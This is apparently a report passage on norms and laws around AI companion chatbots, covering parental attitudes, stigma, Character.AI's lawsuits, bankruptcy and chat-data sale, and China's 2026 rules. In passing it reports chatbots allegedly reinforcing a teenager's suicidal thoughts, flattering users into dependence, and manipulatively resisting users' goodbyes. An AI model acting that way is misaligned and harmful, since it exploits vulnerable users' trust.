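Reddit has forums where people who want to give up companion apps encourage one another. These groups come closer to a self-limiting norm than a private resolution does, because each member knows that the others are trying to abstain and hope that he or she will too. But people join because they already want to quit, so researchers cannot tell how much the group helps without following members and comparing them with people who try to quit alone.

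### What parents allow

Parents' comfort with teenagers using chatbots depends heavily on the purpose. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 American parents of teenagers in autumn 2025. According to Acts Social, 79% were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information and 69% for fun, but only 18% for emotional support or advice. Early telephone companies drew a similar limit when they held that the line was for business and not for chat.

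Pew Research Center found that 42% of parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. It also found that 64% of teenagers used them, while only 51% of parents thought their teenager did. Parents who do not know that their child uses a chatbot cannot stop the child from confiding in it.

SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports that most parents of children aged eight and under also did not want an AI toy to act as a friend, although nearly one in five did. In the June 2026 survey, YouGov found that 69% of parents would definitely not let AI be their child's main friend or companion. But 46% would probably or definitely let AI monitor their child's phone and messages, so some parents who reject AI in the first role would accept it in the second.

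For *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults from Bangladeshi Muslim families about religion, technology and authority at home. One mother in Bangladesh worried that people could become emotionally dependent on AI, and disliked seeing screenshots in which they confided in it like a close friend. Instead of banning it, she set up her children's AI to answer critically and professionally, so that it would not agree with everything or behave too much like a friend.

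Her rule limits the chatbot's manner. Her children can still ask it anything at any hour, but it should be less inviting as a confidant. Her approach has some experimental support, since people in Kirk's trial became less attached to colder chatbots than to moderately warm ones. The rule may be hard to enforce, since a determined teenager could presumably talk the chatbot out of the instruction or open a new account. Biswas and colleagues do not report whether the rule worked, and she was only one of 38 participants. Another mother in the study took whatever problem she had to ChatGPT, including hurtful messages and her son's inattention at school.

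### People who promote new norms

Amelia Miller is a human-AI relationship coach, a job that hardly existed a few years ago. In the KQED podcast episode *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* (2026), she discusses what happens when connecting with a bot starts to feel easier than connecting with people, and warns against relying on bots for intimacy. A coach can help clients who already suspect they have a problem but has no authority over anyone else.

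Some campaigners want to change the words people use. Willoughby and colleagues, whose report comes partly from a research institute at Brigham Young, a Mormon university, advise against calling an AI a "partner" or its use a "relationship". The Vatican similarly says in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), its document on artificial intelligence, that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person. Religious bodies can reach families that would never hire a coach, and their members already expect guidance on marriage and friendship. But changing the vocabulary may have little effect on users, just as Replika's disclaimers about its feelings failed to convince some of them.

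Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises families on media, goes further and says that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18. But its survey found that more than four in ten children aged 9 to 17 had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about AI safety (Common Sense Media, 2026).

Schools have been quicker to make rules about AI, though mostly not about emotional reliance. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that three-quarters of children said their school had discussed what they could and could not use AI for, while just over half had learned at school or elsewhere how to use it safely. Teachers have an obvious reason to care whether a pupil wrote her own essay, but it is harder for them to find out whether she tells a chatbot about her parents' divorce, and less clearly their business.

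### The case against stigma

The stigma of relying on an AI companion often falls on people with the fewest alternatives. One man told Chen and Hiniker that his mother had always been emotionally abusive and that there were family matters he could not discuss with friends. A woman hid her depression and anxiety from friends who preferred her cheerful, and told Claude about them instead. Most participants thought their AI relationship had done them good overall. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists older people and those who struggle to get mental health care as others who might benefit.

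These are users' own assessments, and the longer trials found little lasting benefit to emotional health. But mocking lonely people does not make them less lonely. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) said it felt easier to ask AI questions "without feeling judged". If people turn to chatbots partly because they fear judgement, more of it could lead more people to use them.

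Stigma can also keep people from getting help. Someone who fears she is too dependent on a companion would have to admit to having one before a friend or doctor could help much. Even a company's safeguards can make users feel judged. One user told Eom and colleagues that they felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" when ChatGPT moved their conversation to its safety system.

Friends can still object to how someone uses an AI companion. A friend can say that she misses his company, or that the companion seems to flatter him, without calling him crazy. A partner can reasonably ask to know about an AI romance. These objections concern what the user does and how it affects others, so he can respond by changing his behaviour. If others regard him as pathetic, he has less reason to change and more reason to hide what he does.

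### Who is affected, who knows and who objects

Partners have the strongest claim to be affected by an AI romance. Willoughby and colleagues found that users' relationships were less stable, although people in unhappy relationships may be more likely to seek out an AI. Partners can also impose a serious sanction by leaving, but more than half of the regular users in that survey had not told their partner everything. Parents have authority over their children but often do not know that their children use a chatbot. The strangers who threatened a user over a screenshot were hardly affected, and they could object only because the user had posted it.

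Companion companies have little reason to make use more visible to relatives. Eom and colleagues point out that the apps sell subscriptions for continued access to the relationship, so companies lose income when a customer quits out of shame but not when the customer carries on in secret. Some users said companies had blamed them when they reported disturbing behaviour or had deleted their complaints, which would also make problems harder for other customers to see.

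No study has measured how much people used a companion before and after those around them began to disapprove. The closest evidence is YouGov's finding that, within about a year, young Americans became both more worried about AI and more comfortable with an AI therapist, but this doesn't show whether their use changed. A rule against secret AI romances is more likely to take hold than a general rule against confiding in AI, because a betrayed partner has a reason to enforce it, but it wouldn't affect someone without a partner who talks to ChatGPT every night.

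## Character.AI and the first US companion laws

Relatives and friends seldom know enough about someone's AI companion to object to it. In the United States, the most effective objections came from parents whose teenagers had died or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. They sued Character.AI, and state governments then acted. Within two years of the first of these deaths to reach court, the company had stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters. A year after that, it was bankrupt. The court documents mainly describe a business that cost far more to run than it earned, although the sequence of events looks like a society rejecting a product.

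### Growth and lawsuits

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024) estimates that people had downloaded its app 35 million times by October 2024, 17 months after its release. Monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million in the first half of 2024 to more than 4 million in the summer, which Appfigures took as a sign that many users were children on holiday.

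That October, Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states began investigating after her suit (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) argued that the company had set out to produce emotional dependence through human-like mannerisms, constant validation and a detailed memory of each child.

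The company defended itself partly on free speech grounds, but in May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that basis. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company then asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot generates. In September three more families sued, two in Colorado and one in New York.

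The company settled several of the family lawsuits in early 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused these harms (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) also filed a complaint on 8 January 2026, accusing the company of encouraging suicide, self-injury and isolation, and of exposing minors to sexual content.

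### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day, then progressively less (Fortune, 2025). The change seems to have taken longer than planned. In a sworn declaration a year later, chief executive Colin Adams described several months of restrictions that eventually ended minors' access.

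The company therefore replaced a limit on how much minors could use the app with a limit on what they could use it for. They could still make videos and stories, create characters and reread old chats, but they lost the part of the app most useful to someone who wanted a confidant. JD Supra's *Social Links* reasonably called this a "partial ban".

Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes immediate questions about how the company would identify minors. A 15-year-old who had given a false birth date would keep her companion unless the company's checks identified her as a minor. Australia's experience with social media gives some reason to expect that many minors would get past such checks.

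Character.AI was under pressure from several lawsuits by families and investigations by several states when it acted. JD Supra credits it with acting before a judge forced it to, which is true in the sense that no final judgment had required it to act.

### Bankruptcy and auction

Character.AI, whose legal name is Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court it put more weight on costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes an application in which the company said AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow" and also cited possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators.

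The accounts support the emphasis on costs. Adams's declaration, as summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), shows that the company took in $5.3 million in August 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs, or roughly $6 million a month, so the company would have lost money even without its lawyers and most of its staff. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. But by Rijo's account, the lawsuits and regulators also scared off investors who might have covered the losses for longer.

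The company held an auction on 1 December and announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), a less established source, puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

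Neither sale is final. The court hearing on them moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around the end of the month.

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so the platform has lost nearly all its value. But the new owner intends to keep it running, and a second bidder is ready to buy it if the first deal fails. Both presumably expect adults to go on talking to its characters.

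### Confidences for sale

The bankruptcy drew attention to the possibility that users' chats could be sold, which few can have considered when they first confided in a character. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the proposed sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and internal risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged.

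Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms, arguing that state law barred the company from selling such chats. Earlier, 39 states and the District had asked for an independent ombudsman to check whether a sale would break the company's privacy promises (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*).

After the auction, the company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. It added that adults' information would move with the platform only so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. The exclusion meets part of the states' objection, but the states had also wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors. It may not protect someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 18, or a child who registered as an adult.

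People may tell a companion less if they think a stranger might buy it, though there is no evidence yet that Character.AI's users have done so. Early telephone users had a similar reason for caution when an operator could hear every word.

### Did people use it less?

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Adams's declaration gives a figure of about 12 million users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day there. Taken at face value, these figures imply a 40% fall in users over a period that includes the introduction of the age limit.

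The age limit may not have caused the whole fall. Adams did not specify whether the company measured the 12 million before or after it removed minors from open-ended chat, and the company may have counted users differently each time. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and, by Koebler's account, made the product worse to save money. Either change could have driven adults away. Minors hold a tenth of the American accounts in the proposed sale. If they had also been a tenth of monthly users, losing all of them would account for 2 million of the missing 8 million. Their true share was probably higher, since children have a reason to register as adults.

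Revenue rose over the same period, with monthly advertising income growing from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscription income growing from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million. More marketing and more advertisements per user could produce these increases without anyone becoming more attached, but the increases are hard to reconcile with adults turning against the product.

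Nobody seems to have tracked where the teenagers went. Some may have moved to ChatGPT or another companion app, some may have lied about their age, and some may have stopped confiding in AI. A survey like the one eSafety ran in Australia, with the same teenagers questioned before and after November 2025, could have shown which of these happened. Without one, the age limit shows that a company can withdraw a companion from minors, but not whether minors then rely on AI less.

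### What the new laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is the best-known American law on AI companions. Operators must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

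Operators have additional duties toward users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, and at least every three hours of continuing conversation, remind them of this and suggest a break. They must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to take part in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

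New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and operators must remind adults as well as minors every three hours that the companion is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so New York parents cannot sue under it, while Californians can sue under Senate Bill 243.

Several more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's news digest *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). The attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that nobody can take over Character.AI without the safeguards that companion laws require, so the buyer will inherit these duties along with the users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also ordered companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots. Such an order can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't set rules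 for how a chatbot should behave.

Apart from the rules on sexual content and self-harm, these laws mostly require companies to inform users. Neither state limits how long people may talk to a companion or forbids using one for comfort. Users can ignore the reminder to take a break, just as they can ignore ChatGPT's.

### Three hours or three months

Shi and colleagues found in a trial that people became more willing to choose AI after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that laws like these regulate the wrong thing, because the laws cover single sessions and products sold as companions, while reliance can build up over months of ordinary use of a general assistant.

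The objection that session-based rules miss long-term habits is a strong one. Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion for two hours every evening, the average that Adams gave for Character.AI's users. She never reaches the three-hour mark, so she never sees the reminder that California requires, even if she does this for a year and stops seeing her friends. A boy who talks for four hours on a single Sunday does see it, though that conversation may be harmless.

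California's companion chatbot law may also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, which includes meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can arguably do both, and the exemption for chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help would not obviously cover it. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, which gives the maker of a general assistant more room to argue that the law does not apply.

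To follow a rule aimed at reliance over months, however, a company would have to track and judge users' emotional conversations to tell whether their reliance was growing. The three-hour reminder doesn't require this. Such records could be sold, as Character.AI proposed to do with its risk scores. The cap on chatbots' memory that Shi and colleagues want would avoid this problem, but there is little evidence yet that it would reduce reliance.

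Narrow rules also suit the current evidence. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is clearly dangerous, and a court can establish whether a company had a crisis protocol and followed it. The trials provide much weaker evidence that confiding in ChatGPT every evening harms an adult, and a state that restricted those conversations would have to answer the free-speech argument that Character.AI raised. Lawmakers can reasonably start with crises and children, but those rules alone would not deal with emotional reliance.

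### A rule about children

Parents disapproved of children confiding in chatbots before Character.AI changed its rules. Few parents Pew surveyed in autumn 2025 were comfortable with the idea. The coalition against the data sale includes attorneys general from both parties, so the concern is bipartisan. To this extent, the lawsuits and the age limit reflect an attitude that already existed among adults.

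They may also have begun to create a norm among companies. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that Character.AI at the time called its measures "more conservative than our peers". In *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots*, the campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation quickly urged those three larger companies to copy the restriction. Rivals that still offer open-ended chat to 15-year-olds now have to explain why Character.AI thought it unsafe.

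An age check is not evidence that teenagers themselves have adopted a norm, because it gives them no reason to think that other teenagers avoid confiding in AI or expect them to avoid it.

The parents succeeded largely because the harm they alleged was severe and had affected them too. A mother can sue over her son's death, but someone whose lonely 40-year-old friend has stopped calling has no such grounds for a lawsuit. The company also kept its users' conversations, so ones the family had not seen at the time could become evidence. Restraint also threatened the company less than its critics supposed. Garcia told the Senate that children's dependence meant market dominance, and advertising did reward long use. But each extra hour of conversation used computing power, and a subscriber paid the same $9.99 a month however long she talked. Early telephone companies had a similar reason to dislike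 long calls on flat-rate lines.

Nothing comparable has happened for adults. The states want to protect adults' privacy in the bankruptcy, but they have not asked the buyer to reduce how much adults talk to its characters. An age limit may even make adult use look more acceptable, because it implies that confiding in a chatbot is a problem only for people who are too young. A 17-year-old who lost her companion in November 2025 has since turned 18, so the company's rule no longer gives her a reason to stay away.

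## China's 2026 rules on AI companions

China's rules on AI companions go further than the American state laws because they treat emotional reliance as a danger to adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Around that date, the operators of three of the country's best-known chatbots withdrew the characters that users had built for company, although the rules ban AI lovers only for people under 18.

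### What the rules require

The rules cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide "sustained emotional interaction" to the public in China. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated all 32 articles into Japanese. Under Article 2, emotional interaction includes care, companionship and support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. Because the rules don't define "sustained", it is unclear whether a homework tutor would still be exempt if a pupil told it every night how lonely she was.

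Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship. They can apparently still offer minors other companion services, such as a chatbot friend, but they need a parent's consent if the child is under 14. They must also build a mode for minors that offers time limits and lets parents block particular characters and see a summary of the child's use.

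For adults, the rules mostly concern design and warnings. Companies must not flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must remind the user of the time. California requires a reminder only every three hours, and only for users known to be minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties the Chinese reminder to signs of dependence, but the relevant article of the rules applies it to everyone.

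When a company notices signs of excessive dependence, it must tell the user prominently that AI is generating the conversation. It doesn't have to end the conversation or suggest calling a friend. Replika gave its users a similar message, and at least one took it as evidence that the company was silencing her companion.

If a user clearly intends suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it may have to collect when the user registers. This could reveal a companion that an adult has hidden from his family.

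Two other provisions address problems that arose in the United States. A companion may not keep talking to stop a user from leaving, which would rule out many of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Companies also may not pass conversations to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, so an auction like Character.AI's would be harder to arrange.

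Fines for serious violations are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and at most twice that when someone's life or health is harmed. The power to order a service to close gives regulators more leverage. Companies must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, add companion features or reach a million registered users, and app stores must check the paperwork.

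### What the companies withdrew

Tencent removed custom characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance told users of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, on 3 July that their characters would go offline on the 15th. A day later, Alibaba told users of Qwen that it would disable humanlike and user-created characters on 10 July and the rest of the feature by the 15th (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). According to their notices, the companies treated old conversations differently from one another (甄, 2026, *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*).

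| Chatbot | Characters withdrawn | Old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Hidden, then cleared under the company's data rules |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 10 to 15 July | Inaccessible after withdrawal, so users had to save them first |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an independent legal analysis, reports that Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen had 166 million. These figures include everyone who used the apps, many of whom may never have created a character.

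The rules did not require these companies to remove every custom character. An expert at a Chinese research institute told the state newspaper 科技日报 that the rules put guardrails on such services without stopping the development of custom characters (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026). The companies even removed some characters that were probably exempt. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) mentions characters for language learning and for writing scenes.

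Companies suspended features partly because the rules are vaguely worded. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, says companies would rather suspend a whole feature than guess how much emotion counts as emotional interaction. He also cites the cost of compliance. In *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (李, 2026), someone who works on AI content safety says the companies had not finished the new safety assessments.

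Doubao's notice mentioned only a "product adjustment", which may have been partly true. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites one industry observer who said the companies might also want to spend less on features with little commercial promise. Such features would hardly have been worth a difficult assessment.

In its notice, ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate app for role-play with AI characters. A compliance researcher quoted by 李 suggested that the company was isolating the risk from its main product. Another companion company said it planned no major changes. On 16 July, adults could still find an AI partner, though probably not the same one they had been talking to.

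### Mourning and moving

Just Security describes RedNote users who mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others who were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years and come to regard as a lover. Some parents were relieved. In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that some users felt an "emotional void", much as Replika and GPT-4o users had.

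Other users began moving to different services. *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (刘, 任 and 陈, 2026) describes a great migration of the "cyber population" in early July, by people who had spent a year or two shaping a companion word by word and had less than two weeks to say goodbye. After the rules took effect, the companies behind several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking identity documents, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Those companies may have wanted to advertise their growth, and the article gives no numbers. But at least some users probably did move, since the services were still open and one of the companies withdrawing its companions had recommended its own alternative.

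*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some users suspected the government made the rules to raise the birth rate. The rules do not mention marriage or births, and a government with that aim would have had little reason to leave adult companion apps open. The suspicion still matters because people are less likely to adopt a rule as their own if they think it serves somebody else's purpose.

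*告别“赛博恋人”？* (The Beijing News, 2026) describes a complaint posted on a consumer site by a self-described minor, a member of the group the rules most directly protect. The customer had paid to unlock a companion, but the app kept forcing changes to the companion's personality and had restricted all flirtatious characters. These changes were a success by the rules' standards, but the customer wanted the old companion back.

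### The official case

The government's supporters rely heavily on a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 schoolchildren in seven provinces. Over 60% had used AI. More than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

董's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), a newspaper commentary that supports the rules, says the 20% figure concerned times when the children were troubled. It may not mean, then, that one child in five is withdrawing from human company. A boy who would rather not discuss a bad mark with his father may still talk to his friends about everything else. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (人民日报海外版, 2026), from the overseas edition of the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that nearly half the children turned to AI when something was bothering them. This is better evidence that many children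 confide in AI than the 20% is that they are isolated.

Dong also cites a hospital team's survey of more than 40,000 pupils in Wenzhou, in which about 13% used AI so much that it interfered with normal life. The 13% could include children who could no longer do their homework without it.

Much of the reporting on the rules comes from state media, and the experts they quote mostly approve. In 人民日报海外版, a mother describes a son who started chatting with AI before he reached school age, stayed up late doing it, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable. Her account is believable, but these outlets are unlikely to report on a child whom a chatbot helped. Some criticism has still appeared in China. Xue said that the effect of the rules was still unknown. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) in a university journal, criticises the definitions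 and argues that a person's mental state should also count in deciding who is vulnerable.

The special protections in China's rules depend on age, so a depressed 30-year-old gets the same two-hour reminder as anyone else until the company notices signs of dependence or distress.

### People with nobody else to talk to

The main objection to removing companions is that some people have no good substitute. In a 2026 TechRadar article, a therapist says that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful," a quote the article uses as its title. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and Just Security reports that more than half of them live without their children.

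Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She told the state magazine Beijing Review that it never gets impatient when she forgets and repeats a question (*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, 2026). She mostly asks about the weather, her diabetes and her houseplants, so her assistant probably counts as an exempt service, though it clearly comforts her. The rules also encourage companies to develop companions for old people.

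The month-long trials found little lasting benefit from companions, so people who lost one aren't necessarily worse off. But those trials didn't test the effect of losing a companion modelled on a dead husband. The objection is stronger against the way companies withdrew the characters than against the rules themselves. The rules require companies to give notice before ending a service but don't specify how much, and Doubao's users got 12 days. A gentler law could have required several months' notice and let users move a character to another provider.

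### A precedent in video games

China has limited children's use of a popular technology before. From November 2019, minors could play online games for no more than 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Players had to register under their real names.

David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the limits. Heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, did not fall. Accounts became 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, an increase too small to be meaningful by the standard they had set in advance.

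However, the records did not include players' ages. If only one heavy player in 16 was a minor, stopping all the minors would have reduced heavy play by about 6%, and a modest increase among adults could have hidden that drop. The study is good evidence that the 2019 limits did not change gaming as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they did not change children's gaming.

In September 2021 the government went much further and allowed minors to play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors' share of playing time on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. In 2022 an industry association reported that more than three-quarters of minors played for less than three hours a week, and considered the problem of addiction basically solved.

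Both organisations wanted to show the government that the limits were working. Tencent's figure also counts a child who plays on his grandmother's account as an adult. Some of the fall must be real, since a child without access to an adult's account could hardly play on a Tuesday. But company records cannot show how much play moved to borrowed accounts, or whether children spent the freed hours watching videos.

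The companion rules are weaker than either set of gaming limits. Adults face no cap on use, only a reminder they can dismiss. The rule against virtual partners for minors is stricter, but it depends on companies knowing who is a minor. 人民日报海外版 found that several apps ask adults for their name and identity number, and that some lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But according to Just Security, the app's privacy policy provides only that the company "may" verify a user's age. Children can also register with an adult's details.

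An AI companion is also easier to replace than a game, because a child who loses an AI boyfriend can ask a general assistant to play the part. Doubao and Qwen kept their general assistants, so any effect on reliance depends partly on how those assistants respond to such requests.

### When a law becomes a norm

The Chinese state can act without a complaint from a user's family, which removes the obstacle that made relatives so ineffective in the American and British cases. The company can see the conversations, the regulator can close the company, and a parent who turns on the mode for minors can see an outline of what the child does. The harm the government fears still falls mainly on the user, though officials and experts also describe a wider loss of social skills that would affect everyone. Among suppliers, large companies gave up a feature they could do without, while smaller ones whose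 business depends on companionship have a strong incentive to stay open and take in the users who leave.

None of this requires users to agree with the rules. A norm would show in what people did where the law did not apply. A simple test would be to follow teenagers past their eighteenth birthdays. If many took up AI partners within weeks, only the law had been stopping them. If they stayed away, and said that their friends did too and would think less of them for having an AI partner, they would have partly adopted the limit themselves. Parents' behavior would also be evidence, since a father who refuses to lend his identity number for an AI girlfriend is enforcing the rule himself. Adults ending a conversation at the two-hour reminder would be weaker evidence, because they might just be tired.

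The change in use since July is still unknown, but the data should soon exist. The safety assessments must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, and provincial regulators review the reports every year. If regulators also had figures from before July and from general assistants, they could estimate whether people talked to companions less or moved those conversations elsewhere, though the rules do not require anyone to publish the findings.

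## When limits form and when they do not: the cases compared

The table below compares nine cases on the same five questions. It also lists the main limit still in place in each case, though people may often break it.

| Case | Who bore the burden | Who could see the use | Who could object effectively | What the supplier wanted | Limit that has held | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
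| Telephone | Company, people waiting for the line, person called | Operators, neighbours, anyone in the room | Husbands, companies | Short calls, later more calls | Manners about when to call (time) | Social calls flourished |
| Television | Mostly the viewer | Anyone in the living room | Parents | Long viewing | Rules on children's programmes (purpose) | Rose for half a century |
| Phones at home and school | Classmates, people at the table | Teachers, family, friends | Schools, parents | Long use | School-day bans (place and time) | Down at school, unclear overall |
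| Social media in Australia | Children, including those left out | Platforms, some parents | Regulator | More users | Age limit, widely evaded | Slightly down |
| Email at work | Colleagues, families | Anyone who got a message | Bosses, teams | Constant use | BCG's night off (time) | Down that night, total unknown |
| Replika and GPT-4o | Mostly the user | The company | Company, regulators | Income without scandal | Replika's filter for newer users (purpose) | Unknown, many users stayed or moved |
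| Companions among family and friends | Sometimes partners | Hardly anyone | Partners, parents | Continuing subscriptions | No shared limit | Unknown |
| Character.AI and minors | Teenagers, their parents | The company | Courts, states | Growth, at lower cost | No open-ended chat for minors (age and purpose) | Users down, minors' use elsewhere unknown |
| China's 2026 rules | Mostly the user | Company, some parents | Regulator | Varied by company | No virtual partners for minors (age and purpose) | Unknown |

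The last column has the weakest evidence, because researchers seldom measured use both before and after a limit. Several of the newest limits have also had little time to fail.

### Does the kind of limit matter?

Among adults, limits on place and time have the best record. Callers still ask whether it is a good time to talk, and BCG's consultants took nearly all their scheduled nights off. Rules against telephone gossip and telephoned invitations, which limited what the telephone was used for, collapsed. The two-hour limit on children's television was a limit on amount, and the average child exceeded it.

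There are many exceptions, however. Most Americans thought phones spoiled social gatherings but used them there anyway. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that, in a study of family technology rules, children found it easier to accept a complete ban on Instagram than permission to use it except at dinner. This surprised Hiniker, one of the researchers, but it makes some sense, because a child has to accept a ban only once but must follow the dinner rule every evening with the phone in her pocket.

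Some limits on what a technology is used for have also lasted, such as parents' rules about which programmes children may watch. Some limits on how much it is used have worked too. Good manners on a party line kept calls short because a neighbour might be waiting. The daily app limits in *Digital Addiction* reduced adults' phone use, and China's 2021 restrictions on gaming hours seem to have reduced how much minors played. In both cases software tracked the time, which people are bad at doing themselves.

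The kind of limit therefore matters less than the contrast between gossip and nights off suggests. Limits on place and time usually help someone else who is present or waiting, and that person can usually tell whether the user is keeping to them. Party-line neighbours enforced a limit on amount, but they too benefited from the limit and could tell whether it was kept. The cases differ in too many ways to show whether the benefit to another person or that person's ability to check matters more.

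The newest rules, in Australia, at Character.AI and in China, mainly restrict who may use a service. Adults can agree on an age limit fairly easily because they give up nothing themselves, so an age limit is poor evidence that they would accept a limit on their own use.

### Harm to others, and an audience

To explain where norms come from, the sociologist James Coleman argued in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) that people want a norm when someone's action harms several of them in similar ways and none of them can easily buy or bargain a way out. For example, a non-smoker could pay the smoker at the next table to stop, but then anybody could earn money by lighting up. *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms* (Opp, 2018) sets out and criticises Coleman's account.

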